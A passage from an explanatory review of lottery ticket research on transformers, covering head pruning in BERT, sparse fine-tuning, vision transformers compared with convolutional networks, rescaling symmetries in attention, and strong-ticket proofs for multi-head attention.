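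The table shows four tasks where the comparison is informative. It omits CoLA and QNLI because so many feed-forward layers survived every run that too few others were left to build two equal subnetworks without overlap. It also omits MRPC and RTE, where all three subnetworks scored close to what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The last column shows BERT's design with random weights, pruned to the size of the earlier bad subnetworks, which were larger.

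| Task | Heads in core | Feed-forward layers in core | Core | Random | Bad | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 40 | 4 | 76 | 75 | 77 | 63 |
| QQP | 23 | 3 | 87 | 83 | 87 | 78 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 2 | 84 | 85 | 83 | 78 |
| STS-B | 24 | 1 | 80 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

On MNLI, three subnetworks with no heads or feed-forward layers in common scored within 2 points of each other, and all three scored at least 12 points higher than a larger network without pre-training. This is the study's best evidence that many different parts of BERT can learn the same task. The result depends heavily on retraining, since MNLI's core scored 34% before it, no better than guessing.

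On STS-B, by contrast, the core scored 80, while the other two subnetworks did no better than a network with no pre-training. So at least one task needs particular parts of BERT once the subnetwork is small enough. The experiment doesn't show whether those parts are the 24 heads or the single feed-forward layer, since the masks cover both.

Easy tasks explain some of the success of the bad subnetworks. Without pre-training, a randomly pruned BERT still gets 78% on film reviews, and a system that averages word vectors gets 79%. Prasanna and colleagues think easy tasks are a more likely explanation than linguistic knowledge in every part of BERT. But this explanation doesn't cover MNLI, where pre-trained subnetworks of every kind had a clear advantage.

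Prasanna and colleagues also selected their masks on the same sentences they used for scoring, because GLUE's test answers aren't public. This favours the good subnetworks, so it can't explain why random and bad ones came so close to them. It does cast doubt on the good subnetworks' small leads, such as the 2 points on RTE, but the 67-point gap on STS-B is far too large to come from this bias.

None of these head-pruned subnetworks is a winning ticket in the strict sense, because after retraining the good ones scored 2 to 14 points below full BERT on all eight tasks. The stopping rule makes this likely, since it lets pruning continue until the score has fallen by a tenth. The paper's title is true only in the looser sense that most subnetworks of this size learn most of these tasks fairly well. The subnetworks that Prasanna and colleagues made by pruning individual weights did mostly reach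 full BERT's scores.

### What the surviving heads attend to

Voita and colleagues had found that the important heads in translation models often had recognisable roles. Prasanna and colleagues asked whether the heads that survived every run did too.

A small image classifier, trained on 400 hand-labelled pictures of attention patterns, sorted the patterns into five types taken from earlier work on BERT. In the first four, a head attends to neighbouring words, to punctuation and special tokens, to both, or evenly across a whole sentence. The fifth type, "heterogeneous", covers everything else, and only these patterns could reflect a more complex relation, such as the one between a verb and its object.

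The correlation between a head surviving every run and having a heterogeneous attention pattern was 0.015, practically zero. Attention shares can overstate a token's influence, because a head may attend strongly to a token whose value vector is tiny. When the researchers weighted each share by the size of the vector it multiplies, the correlation was still only 0.025.

This result is partly compatible with Voita and colleagues' findings. The most common role they found for heads was attending to an adjacent word, and Prasanna and colleagues don't classify such heads as heterogeneous. Many of the BERT heads that survived pruning did have this pattern. The near-zero correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that pruning favours heads with complex grammatical roles, but not against it favouring heads with simple positional ones. The measure is also crude, because the classifier makes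 mistakes, heterogeneous patterns aren't necessarily linguistic, and several heads may together encode a relation that none of them shows alone.

### Changing 1% of the weights

A 2026 result seems to go much further than "all tickets win". In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov trained Qwen2.5 models, small open language models from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They updated only a random 1% of the weights. Across 20 different random choices of that 1%, nearly every run matched or beat training all the weights.

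The masks had almost nothing in common. Adewuyi and colleagues measured their overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. For two random masks that each contain a share $p$ of the weights, the expected value is

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 0.005 for $p=0.01$. The measured overlap was also 0.005.

But the other 99% of the weights stayed in the model, frozen at their pre-trained values. A pruning mask multiplies the weights, and Adewuyi and colleagues' mask multiplies only the changes $\Delta$ that training makes to them:

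$$\text{pruning: } f(x;\,m\odot\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{restricted training: } f(x;\,\theta_0+m\odot\Delta).$$

Suppose a model has three weights, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, and the mask is (0, 1, 0). Pruning leaves 0, −0.2 and 0. If training would add 0.1 to every weight, restricted training gives 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8. The model with restricted training still has everything it learned in pre-training. The 20 successful masks therefore show that changes in many different places can improve a pre-trained model, but not how much of the model could be removed. A Qwen model with a random 99% of its weights set to zero would almost certainly produce nonsense.

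On all three models and every task, training as little as 0.05% of the weights worked about as well as full training, though results were sometimes slightly worse. At 0.01%, or about 49,000 weights in the two smaller models, results fell sharply. At 1%, training needed a learning rate 100 times higher than full training did, and runs with masks collapsed more often. Adewuyi and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights.

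Their explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly, so only a few directions of change matter, and a random set of weights is enough to move the model in any of them. They estimated about 44 such directions in a model with half a billion weights. But they used only 150 gradients, which can't span more than 150 directions in any model, so the estimate had to be small. And if only 44 directions mattered, it would be surprising for training to fail with 49,000 adjustable weights.

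The retraining test on BERT removes some parts and lets all the others change. A random subnetwork of heads may therefore succeed because its surviving heads already held what the task needs, or because fine-tuning found a new solution with the parts that remained. MNLI's core rose from chance to 76% accuracy when it was retrained, which shows how large the second effect can be.

### Tickets as families of features

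If very different masks work equally well, they may share a property that isn't visible in a list of heads or weights. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, looked for a shared property in networks small enough to interpret directly. These networks have no attention heads and learn to evaluate logical formulas such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", where each bracketed group is a clause.

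A matrix mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden units, so each weight of a hidden unit affects its response to many inputs. Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix shows how strongly the unit responds to each original input. Clear patterns appear after training; for instance, a unit that helps detect the first clause responds positively to a, b, c and d.

Deleting a weight can create such a pattern. Suppose the mixing turns two inputs, a and b, into a + b and a − b. A hidden unit with weights 0.5 and −0.6 responds to a with strength 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and to b with strength 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If a mask removes the −0.6, the unit responds to both with strength 0.5, so it now detects "a and b" without any training. In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, masking the starting weights alone gave 85.6% accuracy. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues' masks worked on untrained networks.

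Bebchuk and Shavit then compared a ticket with a random mask. Both kept half of the first-layer weights in a network with 32 hidden units, and both trained from the original random weights. The ticket reached 76.7% accuracy, the random mask 73.6% and the full network 77.1%. At the start, the two masks produced the same number of nearly correct patterns, but the ticket had them in 69% of the places where finished patterns later formed, compared with 55% for the random mask.

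The retrained ticket recovered only 53% of the full network's patterns in the same hidden units. It recovered more when matches in any unit counted, because training often moved a clause's detector from a crowded unit to a less crowded one. Some masks gave better accuracy than others while sharing fewer weights with the mask from the fully trained network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of features that can work together, and that a particular mask is only one way to obtain that family. The starting weights still matter, since the same mask lost part of its advantage when the researchers replaced them with new random weights.

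The choice of mask mattered less in wider networks, and with 128 or 256 hidden units, every selection rule that Bebchuk and Shavit tried gave nearly perfect accuracy. BERT's large head subnetworks may tolerate different choices of heads for the same reason, with several heads able to supply each feature that a task needs. Nobody has shown this for BERT, and Bebchuk and Shavit present their result as a finding about small networks that compute logical formulas. Some indirect support comes from models that do have attention. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared retrained language models and found that the residual stream, to which all the heads add their output, was much more stable than the heads.

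## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

Frankle and Carbin's convolutional networks classified images, whereas the transformers in the translation and BERT experiments worked with text, so any difference in how well they perform after pruning could come from the task rather than the architecture. Vision transformers help separate these effects because they also classify images. They cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a token, and pass the tokens through ordinary attention and feed-forward layers. Most of the experiments below use DeiT, a family of vision transformers in three sizes: Tiny (5.7 million weights), Small (22 million) and Base (87 million).

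### Original starting weights against new ones

In *Data Level Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Vision Transformers*, Shen, Kong and colleagues (2022) looked for winning tickets in DeiT-Small. They trained it on ImageNet, pruned its weights, and retrained the remaining weights from either their original values or new random ones. They did the same with ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

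| Network | Weights removed | Full network | Original start | New random start | Rewound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 12% (attention only) | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.5 | – |
| DeiT-Small | 44% | 79.9 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| DeiT-Small | 71% | 79.9 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 83% | 90.3 | 90.1 | 87.9 | – |
| ResNet-20 | 91% | 90.3 | 89.4 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 95% | 90.3 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 89.4 |

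DeiT-Small loses 7 points of accuracy when 71% of its weights are removed, and its original starting weights do no better than new ones. ResNet-20 loses almost nothing at 83% sparsity, and its original starting weights clearly help. Shen and colleagues concluded that ordinary winning tickets are hard to find in vision transformers.

However, the two networks had very different tasks. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 in ten. Matching subnetworks are also hard to find in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and Frankle and colleagues needed rewinding to find them in ResNet-50. Rewinding also helped DeiT-Small. At 71% sparsity, the rewound model scored 2.4 points higher than a copy with new random weights, but 5 points lower than the full model.

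Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made a fairer comparison. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, all on CIFAR-10 and all with the same optimizer. Each went through 20 rounds of iterative magnitude pruning at 20% a round, with a reset to the original starting weights every time. (Their main subject is networks that store a probability distribution for each weight, but they ran ordinary versions as well.)

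In all three networks, the ticket beat both the same mask with new random weights and shuffled masks. In the convolutional networks, new random weights came close to the ticket, as did a mask shuffled within each layer, so much of the tickets' advantage came from how many weights each layer kept. In the vision transformer, both controls did much worse than the ticket, and only the original mask with the original weights did well.

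This is the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found. With the same task and pruning method, the original weights mattered more in the transformer than in the convolutional networks. Kuhn and colleagues suspect this is because a convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a vision transformer has to learn it. They tested only one dataset of small images, so their result doesn't contradict the failure on ImageNet, but it rules out the idea that attention itself prevents winning tickets.

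### Training a sparse vision transformer from the start

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Chasing Sparsity in Vision Transformers*, asked a more practical question: can a vision transformer stay sparse throughout training? Their method, which they adapted from work on convolutional networks, never trains the full model:

1. Give DeiT random starting weights and a random mask.
2. Train it for 7,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on its size.
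3. Remove some of the smallest surviving weights in each layer.
4. Add back the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients, and start them at zero.
5. Return to step 2, changing fewer connections each time, and fix the mask when 80% of the training is over.

A second version removes and adds whole attention heads and feed-forward units and scores the heads much as Michel and colleagues did. The figures show ImageNet accuracy, with the nominal sparsity in brackets.

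| Model | Full | Single weights removed | Heads and feed-forward units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.2 | 71.8 (30%) | 70.1 (30%) |
| DeiT-Small | 79.9 | 80.3 (40%) | 79.2 (40%) |
| DeiT-Base | 81.8 | 81.6 (40%) | 82.2 (40%) |

With 60% of the individual weights removed, DeiT-Small still scored 79.4% and DeiT-Base 81.3%. Removing 40% of the heads and units from the largest model did not reduce its accuracy and made it run 25% faster. Chen and colleagues described sparsity as a possible "free lunch", but they trained the sparse models for 600 epochs (passes through the data), while the published scores for the full models come from 300 epochs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from longer training.

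These sparse models aren't lottery tickets either. The mask kept changing during training, so a connection in the final network might have been added only halfway through. Nobody trained the final subnetwork alone from the beginning, so the result shows that a vision transformer can learn while sparse, but not that a fixed subnetwork would have been enough.

A fixed mask appears to do worse, at least when it is random. In *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues trained DeiT-Small with a random half of its weights for 300 epochs and got 69.3%. In *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025), the full DeiT-Small scored 72.3% to 72.6% after 300 epochs, depending on the optimizer. With half the weights, it scored 72.5% to 73.2% using AC/DC, which alternates between training the full network and a sparse one. The random-mask figure comes from a separate paper, and the full models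 score far below the published 79.9%, so their training was evidently different. Still, the gap of about 3 points suggests that the choice of connections already matters at 50% sparsity.

### How much is due to the optimizer?

In *HORST* (2026), Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz argue that transformers lose accuracy sooner than convolutional networks when pruned because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Convolutional networks usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Transformers usually train with AdamW, which rescales the steps so that all weights move by similar amounts. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, while AdamW moves them about equally. AdamW therefore tends to even out the sizes of the weights, which leaves fewer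 near zero for pruning to remove.

Their optimizer, HORST, follows each AdamW step with a second step that changes large weights more than small ones. The table compares HORST with AdamW for training DeiT on ImageNet with AC/DC pruning. The ResNet-50 row comes from Gadhikar and colleagues, who also used AC/DC.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Drop |
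|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| DeiT-Small, AdamW | 22 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 7.4 |
| DeiT-Small, HORST | 22 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 6.4 |
| DeiT-Base, AdamW | 87 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 5.3 |
| DeiT-Base, HORST | 87 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 1.8 |

The optimizer matters, since HORST adds almost 10 points to DeiT-Small at 90% sparsity. But even with HORST, DeiT-Small, the model closest in size to ResNet-50, loses 6.4 points between 80% and 90% sparsity, while ResNet-50 loses about 1. A more direct test would be to train a convolutional network with AdamW and see whether it becomes hard to prune. Kuhn and colleagues ran a similar test by training VGG-11 with Adam, which is closely related to AdamW. The pruned network matched the full network's accuracy at sparsities below 90%, though on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset. So the optimizer is probably only part of the explanation.

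### Whole filters and whole heads

The closest thing to an attention head in a convolutional network is a filter, which produces one channel of output. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) compared networks that had lost whole filters or channels with networks of the same shape trained from new random weights. The pruned networks kept their remaining trained weights and were fine-tuned, but the new networks did as well or better. This was true whether the experimenters fixed each layer's size in advance or the pruning algorithm chose it. The paper concludes that such pruning is sometimes useful for finding how many channels each layer needs, but not for finding important weights.

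*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for filters. In one of the earlier comparisons, a pruned ResNet-34 scored 72.3% after fine-tuning, while a network of the same shape trained from scratch scored 72.9%. But the fine-tuning lasted only 20 epochs at a small, fixed learning rate, while the new network trained for extra epochs to match the computation used to train the full network. With different settings, fine-tuning scored higher. The disagreement is over fractions of a point that depend on the training schedule, much like the gap of 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU between Behnke and Heafield's rewound and reinitialised translation models.

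The pruned networks in this dispute kept their trained weights, so strictly speaking they weren't winning tickets. *Coarsening the Granularity* (2022), however, found tickets made of whole channels or dense groups of weights. Its method starts from an ordinary mask over single weights, then either restores every weight in the most important channels or rearranges the remaining weights into dense blocks. The resulting networks ran up to 6.67 times as fast. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that large enough random convolutional networks contain structured tickets that need no training.

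New random weights do much worse when the mask covers single weights. Gadhikar and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed:

| Mask | Starting weights | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From AC/DC | AC/DC's own training run | 74.7 |
| From AC/DC | New random weights | 70.6 |
| From AC/DC | Trained signs, random sizes | 74.9 |
| From AC/DC | Trained sizes, random signs | 70.9 |
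| Random | New random weights | 71.6 |

With new random weights, the chosen mask does no better than a random one. Giving each weight the sign it had after training is enough to restore the full score. According to *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), iterative magnitude pruning can fail because rewinding discards the signs found in training, and the smaller network has difficulty relearning them.

Convolutional networks and transformers are therefore fairly similar when whole filters or heads are pruned. In both, a smaller network of the same shape often trains about as well from new random weights, so the surviving filters or heads may show only how many each layer needs. When single weights are pruned, starting values matter in both architectures, but a mask is harder to interpret in attention heads.

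### Fixed filters, changing routes

Suppose a filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels in a row by −1, 0 and 1, so that it responds to a change in brightness from left to right. If pruning deletes the −1, the filter's output no longer depends on the left-hand pixel at any position in any image. Masking filter weights therefore also masks routes, the paths along which information moves.

An attention head's weights are also fixed, but the positions it reads from depend on the input. Deleting the −1 from the toy head's key matrix reduced the attention "herself" paid to "Ann" from 0.867 to 0.468, but the effect would be different with other words in the sentence. A map of the surviving weights therefore doesn't show where the head reads from. Voita and colleagues' positional heads are a partial exception, since they nearly always read from the same relative position, much as a filter does.

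Shen and colleagues attribute the missing tickets to this dependence on the input, arguing that no single mask can suit every image. This explanation is weak because a full vision transformer also uses a single set of weights for every image, and its routes still adapt to each one. The routes of a masked set could adapt too. BERT's tickets used one mask for every sentence, and Kuhn and colleagues' vision transformer also had tickets.

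The argument makes more sense for masks over routes, and Shen and colleagues' next experiment was close to that. They removed patches from each image and redefined a winning ticket as the set of patches that a vision transformer needs for training. They chose the patches using a trained DeiT-Small, which at three points in the network dropped the tokens that received the least attention from the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the final answer. They then trained a model from scratch on only the surviving patches and compared it with one trained on the same number of random patches.

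With 27% of the patches gone, DeiT-Small stayed within half a point of its full accuracy. A head connects every token to every other, so this leaves about 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%, of its routes. In two other networks, Shen and colleagues blacked out the patches instead of removing them:

| Network | Patches blacked out | All patches | Chosen patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny (a vision transformer) | 27% | 81.2 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
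| Swin-Tiny | 49% | 81.2 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 27% | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.9 |

Choosing patches helped the transformer but not the convolutional network, ResNet-50. However, the patches were chosen using a transformer's attention, which may not be a good guide to which patches would help ResNet-50.

Calling these patches winning tickets is a very loose use of the term. The new model keeps all its weights, so there is no subnetwork, and a second, fully trained network has to choose the patches, even for test images. The experiment does show that many image patches are unnecessary. Chen and colleagues found a limit to this when they removed both weights and tokens. DeiT-Small with half its weights scored 79.7% with every token, 80.2% with 5% removed and 77.9% with 30% removed.

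### Removing one route changes the others

A filter adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Deleting one input subtracts that term and leaves the others alone. In a head, the softmax redistributes the deleted route's share among the others. If position $j$ had share $a_j$ and value $v_j$, and the head's average was $o$, the new average is

$$o'=\frac{o-a_jv_j}{1-a_j}.$$

The numerator is what a filter would give, and the denominator comes from the softmax, which scales the remaining shares back up to a total of 1.

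In the toy head, deleting the route from "Ann" to "herself" raises the average from 3.09 to 3.64, because the softmax multiplies the other two shares by about 7.5. If those shares had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 0.49. Deleting the route from "hurt", whose share is only 0.016, changes the average from 3.09 to 3.12. A route with a small share is usually safe to delete unless its value is very large. Deleting a route with a large share also changes how much the head reads from everywhere else, so the damage doesn't reflect only what that route carried.

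This complicates masking routes inside a head, but not masking whole heads, because a layer adds its heads' outputs together. It also can't explain why choosing patches worked in Swin-Tiny, since a blacked-out patch is still a token there and still takes a share of the attention.

### Queries times 10, keys times 0.1

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter less than large ones. In attention, that can be badly wrong, because the scores depend only on the product of queries and keys. Take the toy head again, with $W_Q=(1,1)$ and $W_K=(1,-1)$. Multiply the query weights by 10 and the key weights by 0.1:

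| | Original head | Rescaled head |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Key weights | 1, −1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Query of "herself" | 2 | 20 |
| Keys of "Ann", "hurt", "herself" | 1, −1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 |
| Scores | 2, −2, 0 | 2, −2, 0 |
| Amount written | 3.09 | 3.09 |

The two heads give the same output for every sentence. Suppose we prune half of the query and key weights in each head, smallest first. In the original head, all four weights are the same size, so magnitude can't determine which to remove. In the rescaled head, pruning removes both key weights, so the head spreads its attention evenly and outputs 2.67. If the scaling factors were swapped, pruning would remove the query weights instead. The mask would therefore show which matrix had smaller numbers rather than which weights the head needs.

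Ordinary training makes such an extreme imbalance unlikely because it usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero and affects large ones most. The squares of the toy head's query and key weights add up to 4 before rescaling and about 200 afterward, so weight decay would push the head toward the balanced version. Smaller imbalances can still affect which weights fall below the pruning threshold.

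Convolutional networks have a weaker form of this freedom. Many of them use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) explains that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling can also change which weights are smallest, but it can't make a zero weight non-zero or change a weight's sign. Mixing the coordinates of the queries and keys in attention can do both. Weight signs, which mattered so much in ResNet-50, are partly arbitrary in attention, because flipping the sign of every query and key weight in a head doesn't change the head's output.

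Attention and ReLU layers also differ in how freely their weights can vary without changing the layer's output. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers in the query and key matrices can vary without changing their product. An ordinary head of width $D$ has $D^2$. With six heads of width 64, each DeiT-Small layer has 24,576. A ReLU layer with 1,536 units, the size of DeiT-Small's feed-forward layers, would have 1,536, one scaling factor per unit.

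Rotary position encoding cuts the count for a head from $D^2$ to $D$. For six heads of width 64, the total would be 384, which is lower than the ReLU layer's count. But the example with 10 and 0.1 still works, because this encoding allows any positive rescaling within a pair of coordinates, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) also finds.

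Evidence from convolutional networks suggests that rescaling weights before ranking them can change which connections a ticket keeps without making it worse. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, noticed that weights in one late layer of ResNet-18 stayed below 0.2 in size, while some in the first layer exceeded 1. Ranking all weights together therefore favours some layers over others. They divided each weight's size by the sum of the sizes in its layer before ranking. With 89% of its weights removed, ResNet-20 scored 90.6% under this rule and 90.9% under the ordinary one. Different rules produced tickets with similar accuracy but few connections in common, even from the same starting weights.

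*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) scores weights for pruning in a way that doesn't change when a ReLU unit is rescaled. On ImageNet ResNets, this only matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning, so sensitivity to rescaling doesn't seem to hurt magnitude pruning much there.

An equivalent score for attention would have to use the query-key product, but a mask can't remove just one entry of that product. Each query weight contributes to a whole row and each key weight to a whole column, so deleting either one changes how the head compares many features.

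## Pruning attention that was never trained

The translation, BERT and vision experiments all trained the weights that survived pruning. The search for strong lottery tickets instead leaves every weight at its random starting value and changes only the mask. Researchers first searched networks without attention, then transformers with random weights, and in 2025 a proof extended the idea to attention.

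### How edge-popup finds a mask

Zhou and colleagues, who had put masks on untrained networks, also tried learning a mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, drew a new random mask at every step, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. This reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the constantly changing masks made the gradients too noisy. Their alternative, edge-popup, has no random draws after the start:

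1. Give every weight a random value that never changes, and a score that will.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores and compute the network's output.
3. Use the error to adjust every score, including those of masked weights.
4. Return to step 2 with the next batch of examples.

Step 3 needs a trick. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the same weights on top, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup computes the gradient as if each mask entry were equal to its score. For a weight $w$ from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the update is

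$$s \leftarrow s-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w,$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a higher input to $v$ would reduce the loss, with a derivative of −0.5, and $u$ outputs 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.3 gains 0.03 in score, and a weight of −0.3 loses 0.03. A masked weight can therefore return if it would push $v$ in a useful direction often enough.

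The table shows results on ImageNet. The random networks keep 30% of their weights.

| Network | Weights in use (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights from a normal distribution | 20.6 | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random signs and one size per layer | 20.6 | 73.3% |

The best ticket matches a trained network of about its own size, but scores 5 points lower than the network it came from would after training. Changing the starting distribution so that all the weights in a layer have the same size, with random signs, adds 5 points.

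On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting the possible masks. There are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten, but only ten ways to keep one, so the search has the most masks to choose from when it keeps about half the weights. Tickets whose weights can be trained are often much sparser than this.

### One random layer, many masks

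Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021; not the Shen and colleagues who looked for tickets in vision transformers), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied edge-popup to translation transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. They reused one random layer at every depth, with a different mask each time. The scores did not differ significantly from those of transformers with new random weights for each layer.

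The table gives BLEU scores with half of the random weights kept. The German-to-English dataset has about 129,000 training sentences, and the English-to-German one has 4.5 million.

| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| Random layer, random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Random layer, pre-trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same, twice as deep | 31.51 | 21.76 |
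| The same, twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |

The widest random models reach 98% and 92% of the trained models' scores, but they are twice as wide as the trained models and use embeddings from trained transformers. When the embeddings are random too and the model has no extra width, English-to-German translation loses 10 BLEU.

Trained embeddings may account for much of the performance. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes the reverse experiment, which trains only the embeddings and output layer and leaves everything in between random and unmasked. Such models can solve toy tasks accurately if they are wide enough.

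As with Zhou and colleagues' masks, much of the ability also comes from the search for the mask. For twelve layers of the English-to-German model at its ordinary width, the search uses the training sentences to choose about 44 million mask entries.

More recently, *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* replaced edge-popup's ranking with a gate on every weight, similar to the gates Voita and colleagues put on heads. On CIFAR-10, an untrained ViT-base reached 76% accuracy with 90% of its weights removed. An untrained Swin-T reached 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87% for a trained Swin-T.

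### The first proofs

These experiments found good masks in particular networks, but a proof has to show that a large enough random network almost always has one. The usual proof takes any finished network as the target and shows that pruning can turn a larger random network, the source, into a close copy of it.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first such proof, for fully connected ReLU networks, in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). Their source has two layers for each layer of the target. To copy a target weight, they look for a path through two random weights whose product is close to it. Close matches are rare, so the source needs many paths to choose from. For a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, their bound on the source's width grows as $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

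Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to about $d\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ by adding several random numbers together instead of looking for a single good one. With 10 random numbers there are 1,024 possible subsets, and with 20 there are about a million. A theorem that George Lueker published in 1998 makes this precise. If $n$ numbers are drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, and

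$$n \ge C\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every target between −½ and ½ is within $\varepsilon$ of the sum of some subset. Finding a single number that close would take about $1/\varepsilon$ draws. Pensia and colleagues also proved that a two-layer source can't be much narrower than their bound and still copy every target.

Later proofs covered convolutional, residual and equivariant networks. In an equivariant network, transforming the input, for example by rotating an image, transforms the output in a matching way. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) extended the argument to weights stored with limited precision, where pruning can sometimes copy the target exactly. Most of these proofs still use two random layers to copy one target layer. None covered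 attention, which multiplies two sets of vectors together inside a softmax.

### Why attention needs no extra layer

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proved that a random attention layer with wide enough heads contains a close copy of any attention layer with the same number of heads and input size.

Pruning the source's random query matrix can't, in general, make it resemble the target's, and the same is true of the key matrix. Pruning leaves each entry either unchanged or zero, so if the target has 0.40 where the source has 0.63, the pruned entry can only be 0.63 or 0.

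But a head's scores depend only on the query-key product, so copying the product is enough. Each entry of that product is a sum with one term for every coordinate of the head, and pruning can choose which terms to include. The proof does this in two steps:

1. Prune the key matrix so that each coordinate of the head reads only one input feature. If there are $d$ features and the head is $n$ wide, each feature gets $n/d$ coordinates to itself.
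2. Prune the query matrix to choose which of those coordinates contribute to each entry of the product. Deleting a query weight now removes one term from one entry and affects no other entry.

Suppose the target product has the entry 0.40, and the random head has four coordinates available for it:

| Coordinate | Query weight | Key weight | Product | Query weight kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | yes |
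| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | no |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 | no |

The closest single product is 0.63, which is off by 0.23. Keeping the first two products gives 0.63 − 0.24 = 0.39, which is off by only 0.01. A fifth coordinate would double the number of subsets from 16 to 32. Products of two random numbers aren't spread evenly between −1 and 1, but a version of Lueker's theorem covers them.

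The value and output matrices also appear only as a product, so the same method works for them. In both cases, the attention layer already has the two random matrices that earlier proofs obtained by doubling the depth, so the source needs wider heads but no extra layer.

Attention divides its scores by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the head's width, so the source's extra width would make its scores weaker than the query-key product alone implies. Otsuka and colleagues compensate by drawing query and key weights from a range $n^{1/4}$ times as wide as the range for the other weights. When a query multiplies a key, the two factors of $n^{1/4}$ give $\sqrt n$, which cancels the division.

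### Keeping the error independent of length

The copied scores are slightly wrong, and under a standard bound on the softmax, the total error could grow with the number of tokens. Otsuka and colleagues avoid this by bounding how much each attention weight can change relative to its size.

Suppose each score is off by at most $\eta$. Its exponential then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$ in either direction, and so does the sum that the softmax divides by. Each share therefore changes by at most a proportion $e^{2\eta}-1$ of its value. Since the shares add up to 1, their changes add up to at most $e^{2\eta}-1$, regardless of the number of tokens. If each score is off by at most 0.01, the total change is at most about 0.02.

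If no token's vector is longer than $\alpha$, the head's weighted average of those vectors moves by at most

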